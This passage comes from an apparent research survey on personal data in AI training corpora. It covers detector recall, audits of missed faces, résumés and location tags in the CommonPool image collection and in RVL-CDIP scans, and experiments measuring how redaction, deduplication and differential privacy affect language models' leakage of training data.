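Both audits report precision but not recall. Precision is easy to estimate because the detector has already found the items to check. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen hits are real, precision is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, however large the corpus is. To estimate recall, an auditor also has to look for missed items in all the text the detector did not flag. Elazar and colleagues say that this makes recall hard to estimate, and Šuppa and colleagues do not know the recall of their own tests for spam and mislabelled text.

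A random sample that people read in full would put limits on it. Suppose a detector has made a million detections in a corpus of ten million documents, and a check of the hits shows that 800,000 are real. Readers then go through 2,000 random documents and find six items that the detector missed. Scaled up, that makes 30,000 misses in the corpus, so:

recall = 800,000 / (800,000 + 30,000) = 0.964

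Six misses is a small count, so the true average for a sample of this size could plausibly be anywhere from about two to thirteen. Recall therefore lies between about 0.925 and 0.986. If the readers find no misses, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three per sample, or 15,000 in the corpus, which gives a recall of at least 0.98.

The rarer the misses, the more text someone has to read to find them. In Slovak FineWeb2, about one document in 11,000 has a surviving email address, and the average document is 438 words long. Finding each address would therefore mean reading nearly five million words, which would take more than 300 hours at 250 words a minute. That is a good reason for not knowing an email filter's recall. Names are far easier to study. If two pages in five contain one, as in the scraping records, a few hundred pages would supply enough names for a useful estimate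 of a name detector's recall, so reading time is a poor reason for not knowing it.

Manual review also exposes personal data to the reviewers. Subramani and colleagues decided against annotating whole documents because they would have needed a large pool of annotators, which would have exposed the data to more people. A small trusted team could handle a few hundred pages, but not millions of words.

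Auditors can read fewer documents by using the method Walia and colleagues applied to police reports, in which people label only a sample to correct a language model's counts. A second detector also helps by finding personal data that the first one missed. The older tool's phone pattern cannot match numbers with the +1 country code, and R&R's results imply that the Pile contains about 29,000 of them. Dolma's makers used the older tool, according to Subramani and colleagues, so their corpus probably still contains such numbers. Comparing two detectors gives only a minimum count of misses, since both can miss the same item, such as a Slovak mobile number.

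### Corpora that outsiders cannot read

All these methods require access to the text. The developers of most leading commercial models do not release their training corpora, so outsiders cannot draw a sample, count placeholders or run a second detector. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the makers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data.

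For models with closed corpora, researchers can study only what developers have written about the data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examines whether the developers of 41 models from 17 families keep disclosing, from one release to the next, what they had documented before. Even a full description of a redaction pipeline would list the types of data it targets but not how many items it missed. The Slovak audit could count missed email addresses because FineWeb2's makers published the filtered text. A developer with a closed corpus could run the same check internally and publish the result, or let an outside auditor read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

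## Audits of faces, scanned documents and metadata in image corpora

DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, whose curators try to protect the people shown by blurring their faces. Anyone can download the collection, which allowed Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) to check the blurring in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They estimate that it missed real people's faces in at least 100 million images. They also found names, résumés, identity documents and map coordinates, which face detectors aren't designed to find.

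People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times. Outsiders do not know whether any commercial model was trained on it. But it overlaps substantially with an older collection, LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

### How CommonPool blurs faces

The curators released CommonPool in 2023 as a table of links, captions and other data, without the image files. They ran a free face detector called SCRFD on every image and added the position of each detected face to the table. To get the images, users run a script that downloads each one from its original website and blurs the listed faces.

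The blurring happens on the user's computer, and the user can switch it off with a setting. Anyone who wants to collect faces can also use their stored positions to extract them.

The curators compared SCRFD with Amazon Rekognition, a commercial detector, on 3,293 random CommonPool images. An image counted as a hit only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Images with a missed face | Images wrongly flagged |
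|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 75.87% | 90.53% | 50 | 152 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 86.09% | 93.75% | 33 | 80 |

The curators published only percentages, so the counts in the last two columns are calculated from those. The counts imply that 528 of the images show a face. Rekognition did better than SCRFD on both measures, but Hong and colleagues suggest that the curators chose SCRFD because it is fast and free. With so few misses, chance could explain part of the three-point gap in recall.

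A recall of 90.53 per cent leaves many faces undetected in a collection of this size. In the curators' own test, SCRFD missed a clearly visible face in 50 of 3,293 images, or 1.5 per cent. The same rate across 12.8 billion images would give about 194 million images with a missed face, with a sampling error range of roughly 145 to 255 million.

To limit computation, they shrank each image to fit a square 224 pixels wide before running the SCRFD detector, and this probably made it miss more faces. The stored images can be up to 512 pixels across, and a face 30 pixels wide in an image that size shrank to about 13 pixels.

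### Counting the missed faces

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of CommonPool. They then drew 100,000 entries at random and ran the face detector Rekognition on them. Rekognition marked at least one face in about 19,000 of these images, while SCRFD, another face detector, had marked at least one in about 25,000. Much of the difference is probably false alarms by SCRFD, which has lower precision. Rekognition also marked a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had marked none.

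The auditors looked at all 1,445. They found real people in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357 and no face at all in 234. Scaling up the first number gives the estimate for the whole collection:

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images

Hong and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 100 to 119 million for the number of images with an unblurred face. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the true number is probably well above it.

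One reason is that Rekognition misses faces too. By the curators' figures, it fails on one in 16 images that show a face. If its misses were independent of SCRFD's, both detectors would fail on about 12 million images in the collection. Tiny or badly lit faces are hard for any detector to find, so the real number is probably higher.

The estimate of 109 million also leaves out images in which SCRFD found some faces but missed others, such as a team photograph with ten players blurred and one left sharp. In roughly 1,550 images where SCRFD found at least one face, Rekognition marked more, but the auditors did not check these by hand. If 59 per cent of them contain a real missed face, the same share as in the images the auditors did check, the total rises to about 227 million. That is close to the 194 million implied by the curators' test, which used different images and a different method.

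These totals refer to all 12.8 billion links. By April 2025 about a fifth of the links no longer worked, so a new download would contain fewer images and fewer unblurred faces.

Most of the missed faces are hard to identify. More than half cover less area than a 20-by-20-pixel square, and at that size few people could recognise a stranger from the face alone. But the auditors also found many sharp, high-quality faces. In 52 of the 854 images, the caption or the picture itself contained a name. In another count, 155 images included a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

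If those shares hold across the collection, almost 7 million images combine an unblurred face with a name, and about 6 million show an unblurred young child. Face size matters less for identification when a name appears beside the face, as in the profile-picture screenshots the auditors describe. The figure of 100 million is a good measure of how often the detector fails, but it overstates how many people a viewer could recognise.

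### Which faces the detector misses

Hong and colleagues tested whether SCRFD fails on some faces more than others by comparing 400 images in which it had found the face with 400 in which it had not. Each image showed one person, whose age and gender came from Rekognition.

| Average | Face found by SCRFD | Face missed by SCRFD |
|---|---|---|
| Face size | 100.4 | 29.6 |
| Brightness | 119.6 | 98.2 |
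| Share classified as female | 42% | 33% |
| Estimated age | 34.3 | 26.2 |

The missed faces are much smaller. The paper describes face size as an area but gives no unit. A face with an area of 30 pixels would be between five and six pixels wide, too small for an auditor to confirm by eye, so the figures are more likely to be widths in pixels.

The gender shares imply that SCRFD missed men's faces about 1.5 times as often as women's. This does not show that gender is the cause, because the auditors compared one feature at a time and men may more often stand further from the camera, for example in pictures of sports matches. Hong and colleagues also warn that Rekognition's estimates of age and gender have their own biases. Rekognition may well underestimate the age of a blurry 20-pixel face, which would make the missed people seem younger than they are.

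The difference in brightness is even harder to interpret. The auditors did not record skin tone, so they cannot tell whether a dark picture shows a person with dark skin, a person in a dim room or both. They cite earlier research that found that the accuracy of face and person detectors varied by skin tone. Their results are consistent with that finding but cannot be used to test it.

The curators had tested for bias differently, by running SCRFD on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. It found the central face in every image, which is good evidence that the detector works on clear portraits of people from all the groups in FairFace. But because there were no errors, the test cannot show which groups the detector would miss more often in harder pictures. Testing that would require varying skin tone while keeping face size, pose and lighting the same,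 much as Xiao and colleagues changed only the names in their hospital notes.

Such a test matters for training corpora because faces in their pictures are often hard to detect. Two detectors could both score perfectly on portraits, but one could leave far more dark-skinned people unblurred than the other in the backgrounds of street photographs.

### Captions, résumés and identity documents

Even perfect face blurring would leave personal data in captions. CommonPool's curators removed pornographic and abusive captions but did not redact names, email addresses or identity numbers. Hong and colleagues searched a thousandth of the collection for captions and text in images that linked a full name to a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. After checking the results by hand, they found 142 examples. Many concern celebrities, but one caption names a school student at an event for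 queer people. The student had supplied the photograph for a news article.

Faces appear in 139 of these examples, and SCRFD had marked a face in 119 of them. A user who downloads the other 20 with the normal settings gets an unblurred face together with a name and a sensitive fact. In the 119, blurring hides the face but leaves the name and the fact.

The auditors also ran Presidio on the captions and on text extracted from the pictures with optical character recognition (OCR). Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million pictures. Many of these detections were wrong, so the auditors used them only to choose what to inspect. Their results on text are therefore examples and minimum counts.

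The auditors' most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés or cover letters, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously fictional documents left 805. The auditors confirmed 168 of these by finding a public profile or news report online that shared the applicant's name and at least three other details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

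The sample is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 matches correspond to about 168,000 résumés of confirmed real people in the whole collection, with a reported interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Requiring an online match guards against counting invented people, but it also excludes anyone without a public profile. If most of the 805 documents are genuine, the total is several times higher. The search also missed documents that the OCR software could not read and résumés without the English keywords.

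A résumé contains much of the personal data that the text detectors in earlier chapters look for, along with other personal details. Of the 168 résumés, 112 give a postal address, and most give a phone number and an email address. Some list a date of birth, a passport number, a disability or a criminal record check. Others give the name of the applicant's father, the children's dates of birth or a referee's contact details, which exposes people who never published anything themselves. Face blurring would hide the applicant's photograph but leave all of this text readable.

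Hong and colleagues also found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers, but do not estimate how many. They traced one social security number to a military document posted by a social media account in the person's name. CommonPool links to a copy on a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the number from the collection.

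Deleting every copy of a picture would not remove its caption, because CommonPool stores captions in its own table. Of the links that failed in April 2025, 19 per cent did so because the website blocked access. Anyone who downloads the table can still read the captions of those pictures.

### Location tags

An image file can also hold information that isn't visible in the picture. Cameras and editing programs write Exif tags into the file, which may record the time, place, photographer and owner of the camera. People who upload photographs are often unaware of these tags. CommonPool's download tool extracts the tags from every image and saves them alongside it.

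In the 12.8 million entries that Hong and colleagues downloaded, about 102,000 images had location tags. The tool had garbled their contents, so they extracted the tags again for 5,000 of these images and found a precise latitude and longitude in 28.6 per cent. About 6 per cent of the images with precise coordinates also had a full name in another tag.

Scaled up, this comes to roughly 29 million images with exact coordinates, about 1.8 million of which also carry a name. The name usually belongs to the photographer or the camera's owner, who may not appear in the picture. Even so, a photograph of a cat on a sofa, tagged with the cat owner's name and the living room's coordinates, reveals where that person lives.

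Exif tags are far easier to redact than faces or captions because removing them requires no detector. A developer can delete the whole block from every file without missing any tags. This does not harm a model that learns only from pixels and captions. Because such a model is trained without the tags, it cannot reproduce them, and they mainly endanger people whose photographs are in the stored dataset.

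### Models trained on blurred faces

The curators tested whether blurring faces harms the models CommonPool is meant to train, which learn to match images with captions. They trained models on two selections of images, each with and without blurred faces. Blurring lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 20.9 to 19.6 per cent with one selection and from 28.7 to 28.2 per cent with the other. Average performance across 38 tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points in both cases.

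The loss is small, as it was for the ImageNet classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained. Few of the tasks depend on faces. The curators expect a larger loss in a model that generates images, because it would have few clear faces to learn from.

Blurring faces did not stop the models from learning to classify people by gender. The curators' best model trained on CommonPool's blurred images assigned the labelled gender to 91.7 per cent of unblurred portraits from FairFace. A similar model whose training data also included unblurred images from other sources reached 93.9 per cent, so blurring made at most a modest difference.

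The same model classified people as white or non-white with 86.4 per cent accuracy, which the curators describe as well above chance. This is weaker evidence than the gender result, because six of FairFace's seven racial groups count as non-white, and a program that always answered "non-white" would be right far more than half the time.

The curators suggest that the model learned from faces that SCRFD missed, from skin colour or from clues outside the face. Hair and clothing remain visible after blurring, and a caption that mentions "a woman" links them to a gender. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes, so the result does not show that the missed faces caused it. Guessing a person's gender is also much easier than identifying the person, although researchers have identified people from blurred faces too.

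### Personal data in 400,000 scanned pages

CommonPool is far too large for people to inspect in full, so its auditors could count only what their searches found. RVL-CDIP, the standard test for software that sorts documents by type, has 400,000 scanned pages and is small enough to check in full. The pages come from the internal files of US tobacco companies, which had to release them during lawsuits, and most date from the 1950s to 2006.

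In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that nine annotators checked the pages for eleven types of sensitive data and found at least one in 15,956 documents, or 4 per cent. Two people examined about half of the pages, and an expert examined the rest alone. The annotators did not record names, which appear on most letterheads and memos, so many more pages contain personal data in the legal sense.

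Larson and Leach also ran four detectors on the text that Amazon's OCR software extracted from 1,773 annotated documents. For each type of data, the table gives the number of items the annotators found in the whole collection and each detector's recall, which is the share of documents containing that type in which the detector found it. A dash means the detector does not support the type.

| Type | Found by hand | Presidio | Google DLP | Amazon Comprehend | Microsoft Azure |
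|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12,800 | – | 0.82 | – | – |
| Place of birth | 6,125 | – | – | – | – |
| Marital or parental status | 4,228 | – | – | – | – |
| Home address | 3,908 | – | – | – | – |
| Citizenship or nationality | 2,647 | – | – | – | – |
| Social security number | 2,342 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Home telephone number | 1,801 | – | – | – | – |
| Sex or gender | 602 | – | 1.00 | – | – |
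| Age | 219 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Health | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| Religion | 43 | – | – | – | – |

The detectors support only four of the eleven types between them. Google supports all four, which make up 46 per cent of the items in the table, and Presidio supports two, which make up only 7 per cent.

The table makes the gap look somewhat wider than it would be in practice. The detectors look for addresses and phone numbers but cannot distinguish home numbers from office numbers, and Larson and Leach wanted only home numbers. A developer who redacted every phone number would remove the home numbers, but would also blank out many letterheads. For home addresses and phone numbers, the weakness is therefore as much over-redaction as missed data. Developers have no similar way to catch personal details such as "divorced, two children" by redacting a whole category that the detectors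 already find.

The detectors' recall differs even for types of personal data that all four support. If their recall on social security numbers held across the collection, Presidio would miss about 70 of the 2,342 numbers, Google 160, Amazon 540 and Azure 700.

Presidio's lead should not count for too much, because Larson and Leach do not report precision, and Hong and colleagues found that Presidio flagged random sequences of digits and letters as identity or account numbers. Recall by document may also overstate performance, since it does not show whether a detector found every number on a page.

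### Why detectors miss a number on a form

Many of the missed social security numbers are legible, but the detectors rely on a nearby word such as "SSN". On a form laid out as a table, that word may be in a column heading far above the number. Some biographical sketches give the number in brackets after the person's name, with no label. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had the same difficulty with unlabelled phone numbers.

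Scanned forms are especially hard to redact because part of their meaning depends on layout. Larson and Leach reconstruct a citizenship field with the printed option "U.S." followed by a space marked "Other", where the applicant has typed "Sweden". A program that masked the words next to the field's label would hide "U.S.", which was on every copy of the form, and leave "Sweden" visible.

OCR must first read the page correctly. The recall figures above already include Amazon's reading errors on typed and handwritten office documents, but images from the web are harder to read. Hong and colleagues typed out the visible text in 100 random CommonPool images and compared it with the output of four free OCR programs. PaddleOCR found 68 per cent of the words, EasyOCR 47 per cent, Tesseract 18 per cent and TrOCR 8 per cent.

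A text detector cannot mark a word that the OCR software has not read. If PaddleOCR reads 68 per cent of names and a detector finds 97 per cent of those, the combined recall is about 66 per cent. The 68 per cent figure comes from a small test that covered all kinds of words, so the true figure for names could be higher or lower. A model trained on the images may still learn to read words that the OCR software missed and that were therefore left unredacted.

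General language models may not solve the problem either. Larson and Leach cite a 2026 evaluation, partly on RVL-CDIP, in which several such models found social security numbers less reliably than a pattern-based method.

### Replacing text inside a picture

The annotators had drawn a box around each sensitive item, so Larson and Leach could redact the pages without relying on a detector. They replaced most items with invented ones of the same kind. Their program erases the original text and fills the gap with the texture of the surrounding paper. It then picks the closest of 19 typefaces, matches the size and slant of the nearby words, and roughens the new text so that it looks scanned. The date 7/31/84 might become 5/31/55. A number that appears twice on a page gets the same replacement both times.

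Larson and Leach tested the effect of replacement on 445 résumés with a model that sorts documents by type. No résumé's label changed, so the true rate of changed labels on similar documents is probably below 0.7 per cent.

However, this was an easy test, because the sensitive items cover less than 2 per cent of most affected pages and changing a birthday does not stop a résumé from looking like one. Plain black or white boxes over the same items did not change any labels either. Realistic replacements should be more useful in other tasks, which Larson and Leach did not test, such as training a model to answer questions about a form. The model could learn to answer a question about the date of birth from an invented date, but not from a black box.

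Almost 4 per cent of the marked regions, including signatures and statements about health, had no standard format for the program to imitate, so it left them blank. The names stay on the pages, so a reader of the new version can still learn that a particular person applied for a job at a tobacco company, but cannot see the person's real social security number.

Any item that the annotators overlooked also remains in the new version, though it is harder to spot among the invented ones. Researchers have built four smaller collections from the same archive, and the annotators found another 86 social security numbers in them. Larson and Leach redacted these as well, but the original files of all five collections are still available from their existing sources.

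## Training experiments with and without redaction

An identifier that survives redaction can reach a model's users only if the model learns and later reproduces it. To measure how often this happens, researchers train a model twice with the same settings, once on the original text and once on a redacted copy. They then try to extract personal data from both models. If they recover less from the model trained on redacted text, redaction is the likely cause.

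### The same model on raw and redacted text

Lukas, Salem and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned the model on European Court of Human Rights cases, on Enron emails and on Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities. For the redacted versions, they combined Presidio with the name recogniser Flair and masked everything the two tools marked. They also trained versions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record.

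In their extraction attack, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and has the model write about four million tokens. In the reconstruction attack, the attacker has a redacted sentence, such as "MASK was treated for depression in Leeds", collects names the model generates, and picks the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. In the inference attack, the attacker also has a list of 100 candidates that includes the right one. The researchers ignored anything GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning, because the model may have learned it from public web pages.

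The table gives the results for one of the larger versions of GPT-2 on the court cases. The membership test measures how well an attacker can tell training sentences from new ones.

| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy | Redaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of items recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: share guessed correctly | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
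| Inference from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership test (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The zeros for leakage after redaction arise partly because the researchers used the same tools to redact the training text and to find personal data in the models' output. If the tools did not recognise "May" as a name, they left it in the training text and did not count it when the model reproduced it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite recall on such court cases of 84 to 93 per cent for a recogniser trained on them and 77 per cent for one that was not.

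If the tools miss between 7 and 23 per cent of the items, and the model leaks those at the unprotected rate of 23 per cent, the corrected extraction rate would be roughly 1.6 to 5.3 per cent of all items. The 3 per cent measured under differential privacy lies inside that range, so the table does not establish that redaction prevents more extraction than differential privacy.

Redaction also did little against the membership test. A score of 0.82 means that, given one training sentence and one new sentence, the attack ranks the training sentence higher 82 per cent of the time. Identifying training sentences can matter if, for example, everyone in the training data was a patient at the same clinic. Adding differential privacy lowered the score to chance without raising perplexity any further. But on the healthcare reviews, it reduced extraction only from 13.6 to 6.5 per cent.

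### Later comparisons

Planting invented identifiers avoids the circular measurement, because researchers know what to look for. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, planted 20 invented identifiers, such as device addresses and host names, ten times each among 3,000 synthetic computer-security records. In the redacted version, a tool replaced each identifier with a code that only the holder of a secret key could reverse.

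They then ranked each planted identifier against 100 similar ones by how strongly the model expected it:

exposure = log₂(101) − log₂(rank)

An identifier ranked first has an exposure score of 6.7, and one the model has never seen scores about 1. Four small models trained on the raw records had average scores between 3.5 and 5.0. Redaction lowered the exposure of the original identifiers by 40 to 61 per cent, and the models barely memorised the codes. The tool covered every type of identifier the researchers had planted, so the experiment measures the effect of redaction when the tool misses nothing.

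*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* comes closer to ordinary use, with medical and legal chats redacted by Presidio, but it tested only the usefulness of the models trained on redacted chats and did not attack them. When a model was fine-tuned on the raw medical chats, an attacker who knew only a user's name and had 50 guesses found the email address of 15.9 per cent of users. The same attack on the model before fine-tuning succeeded for 7.9 per cent, so about half of the successes did not need data memorised from the chats.

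Presidio left many place names, including home towns, in the training text. But it masked every email address and nearly all names, and a model cannot easily connect a town with a person whose name is missing from the training text.

Redaction protects against extraction only if it comes before training. *R.R.* (2025) describes an attack by someone who has the redacted text and can query a model trained on the original. The attacker prompts the model to reproduce the text without masks, then ranks the names in its outputs. A developer who publishes a redacted dataset and a model trained on the original therefore makes the attack easier.

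### Repetition and duplicates

Lukas and colleagues found that an item that occurs twice as often in the training data leaks about twice as often. Repeated items may differ from rare ones in other ways, so Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added each of 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set between one and 50 times, then gave the model the text that had preceded each value.

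Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, completed 16 per cent of the values it had seen in five copies, 64 per cent of those in ten and 95 per cent of those in 20. Gemma 2 reached 88 per cent at ten copies. Gemma 3 reproduced almost nothing up to ten copies but 62 per cent at 50. A further test on Gemma 2 used the same 50 values at every level, and extraction rose from zero with one copy to 90 per cent with ten. Repetition therefore caused the increase, but no single number of copies is safe for every model.

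*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information* found no consistent effect of repetition for items with fewer than ten copies. This is compatible with Noor and colleagues' result because they repeated a whole passage and then used its exact wording as the prompt, whereas the chats mentioned the same detail in different conversations. Developers can also remove identical passages more easily than other kinds of repetition.

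Removing duplicates complements redaction because it works without recognising personal data. If a detector misses a phone number on a web page, it will also miss it in nine identical copies of that page. Deleting the copies reduces ten mentions to one. Going by Gemma 2's figures, a number mentioned ten times would almost certainly be extracted, while a number mentioned once would not. Removing duplicate pages does not help when the number appears on ten different pages.

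*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tests a method for that second case. The method removes email headers that contain a repeated address and keeps the rest of the message. It has to recognise the address first, so it misses any address the detector misses.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that memorisation of sensitive details keeps growing well after a model stops improving on new text, and levels off only after roughly ten times as many passes over the data. Small datasets and high learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) also increase memorisation. Stopping early helps least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text, such as a phone number that a filter has missed.

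### Emails that surface later in training

A model can leak an email address that appears only once in its training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned a larger version of GPT-2 on that text. They saved the model after every tenth of the training and gave each saved version 25,000 short, unrelated prompts from web pages. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in any of the answers.

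Some addresses appeared in the model's answers soon after it trained on them, and some of these later disappeared. Others did not appear at first but could be extracted after the model trained further on different text. The researchers call this delayed effect assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed.

The later text often contained part of the address, such as a first name. When the researchers removed text that overlapped with the names in 177 such addresses and repeated that stage of training, only ten were still extractable. Part of this drop would probably have happened anyway, because in a separate test on four addresses, training on fresh text from the same source made them extractable in 36 per cent of trials. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would have been extractable, so the fall to ten is still strong evidence that overlapping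 names are a cause.

A developer who tests a model and finds no leaked addresses cannot rely on that result after training the model further. Properly redacting the new data would not remove this risk, because the leaked address comes from the old data. Redaction might reduce the risk if the detector also removed names that overlap with the address.

### Adding and removing other people's data

The same researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all. Addresses that had been in the data from the start also became easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. If removing addresses has the reverse effect, a filter that removes most email addresses also gives some protection to those it misses. However, *TRAP* found that models memorise rare details more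 strongly, which suggests that the missed addresses could become easier to extract, so the net effect on them is uncertain.

Borkar and colleagues also tested removal by deleting every address they had extracted, retraining the model from the same starting point and repeating the attack with the same prompts. The attack extracted new addresses, and the prompts stopped producing any only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Other prompts might still have extracted some.

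The researchers retrained the model five times without removing anything, and those models always revealed fewer new addresses than the ones trained after a removal, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the new addresses. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a high probability. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Total leakage can therefore fall while the risk to particular people rises, and a developer who deletes only the data of people who ask may expose others who did not.

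### The privacy onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, had already found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on small labelled photographs. They used a membership test, which measures whether an attacker can tell that a picture was in the training data, and did not extract any pictures. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of a set of 50,000 photographs to calculate how vulnerable each one was.

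When set to wrongly flag one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training data, the attack correctly identified 1.5 per cent of those that were. Most of its successes involved the same few unusual or mislabelled pictures. Leaving the 5,000 most vulnerable pictures out of the count reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent. When the researchers instead removed those pictures from the training data and retrained the model, the attack identified 0.6 per cent of the remaining training pictures, rather than the expected 0.1 per cent.

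They ruled out noise, because repeating the measurement gave almost identical scores, and the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random pictures changed little. The effect also remained after they deleted duplicates. They favor the explanation that pictures become unusual once more unusual ones are removed. For example, a photograph of a white peacock stands out less in a set that also contains an albino one.

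The experiment removed whole pictures, whereas redaction removes details and leaves the rest of the record in place, so the effect of redaction may differ in size. The result still weakens the case for a shortcut in which a developer attacks a trained model, redacts only the data the attack extracts and treats the rest as safe.

### From email addresses to other data

Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses but expect their methods to work for other types of personal data with minor changes. That seems most likely for names and usernames, which, like email addresses, share parts with other text. A phone number rarely overlaps with anything except copies of itself, so later training data contains less text that could trigger it.

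Leakage also differed by type of personal data in other experiments. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), the most effective attack for addresses recovered 6.3 per cent of the email addresses and 4.6 per cent of the phone numbers in Enron messages used for training. In messages the model had not seen, the attack recovered about 0.1 per cent of each, so nearly all of the leakage came from memorisation. Lukas and colleagues extracted email addresses from a model trained with differential privacy but no phone numbers of similar length, probably because an address often contains its owner's name. Attempts to recover dates of birth in the medical and legal chats succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time, even when the attacker held the redacted record.

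*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one small pathology dataset, fine-tuning increased the leakage of names but reduced the leakage of postcodes, which the original model already tended to produce. A low extraction rate for one type of personal data, such as email addresses, is therefore weak evidence that other types are safe.

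### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the outcome of training. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value means more privacy. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000.

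Suppose a model trained without Ben Morgan's record would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing his phone number, perhaps by a lucky guess. The table gives the highest chance the guarantee allows if the model is trained with his record and δ is 1 in 100,000.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of revealing the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |

Lukas and colleagues used an ε of 8, and Noor and colleagues mostly used 5. The formal guarantee is loose at these values, so the low leakage both groups measured is better evidence of protection than the guarantee is.

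Training normally adjusts the model to fit each example better. DP-SGD, the usual private version, shortens any example's adjustment that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), then adds random noise to the sum of the adjustments. As a result, no single example can move the model far, and the noise hides most of its effect.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, but personal data often appears in several. For a phone number in k records, the standard calculation multiplies ε by k. With 50 copies and an ε of 5, the result is 250, and a bound of e^250 is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy hides who contributed a record, so if several coworkers write about Jane's cancer, it can protect each writer while the model still learns about Jane.

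Even so, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from the models they trained with an ε of 5 in 9,600 attempts, including attempts on values with 50 copies. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in Llama, but the model still reproduced every value with 50 copies. Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without it.

Some of the benefit credited to the noise may come from shorter training. Kapelinski and Kreutz cut the number of adjustments in ordinary training from about 2,400 to 300, to match their private set-up. On average, this alone lowered exposure by as much as the private set-up had, and adding noise made no significant further difference. Noor and colleagues trained all versions for equally long, so the noise did matter in their experiment.

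Differential privacy greatly reduced accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent and Gemma 2's from 87 to 74 per cent. VaultGemma, a Google model, fell from 54 to 32 per cent, about what random guessing among three answers would give. If a model learns so little about its task, that may also be why it does not leak personal data. More noise does not always reduce leakage, since *Unintended Memorization* found that differential privacy sometimes increased extraction on the small pathology set.

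The guarantee also covers only the stage of training that uses differential privacy. Google trained VaultGemma from scratch this way, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model reproduced 46 per cent of the values with 50 copies. Likewise, *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) points out that protecting the fine-tuning data does not protect personal data that the original model had already learned.

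*TRAP* uses a penalty that needs neither a detector nor noise and is meant to avoid the loss of performance. The developer splits the data in half, trains a reference model on one half and the target model on the other, and penalises the target whenever it gives a word a much higher probability than the reference does. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. The method is less suited to repeated data, because if a phone number appears in both halves, both models learn it and the penalty has no effect.

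### Why redaction alone sets no limit on leakage

The expected leakage from a redacted corpus is a product of three numbers:

items leaked = items in the corpus × miss rate × share of missed items that an attacker can extract

If a corpus contains 100 million items of personal data and redaction has a recall of 98 per cent, two million items remain. An attacker who can extract 1 per cent of those obtains 20,000, or 460,000 at the 23 per cent rate that Lukas and colleagues measured without protection. Developers seldom know the miss rate on their own corpus. The extraction rate depends on the model, how often the data is repeated, and the attack, so it can rise after release if somebody invents a better attack.

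A developer could estimate how many items survive redaction by having people read a random sample of the redacted text. No attack can extract more items than survive. But the estimate would not put an upper limit on the risk to someone whose name the detector never recognises.

### Combining a detector with a formal guarantee

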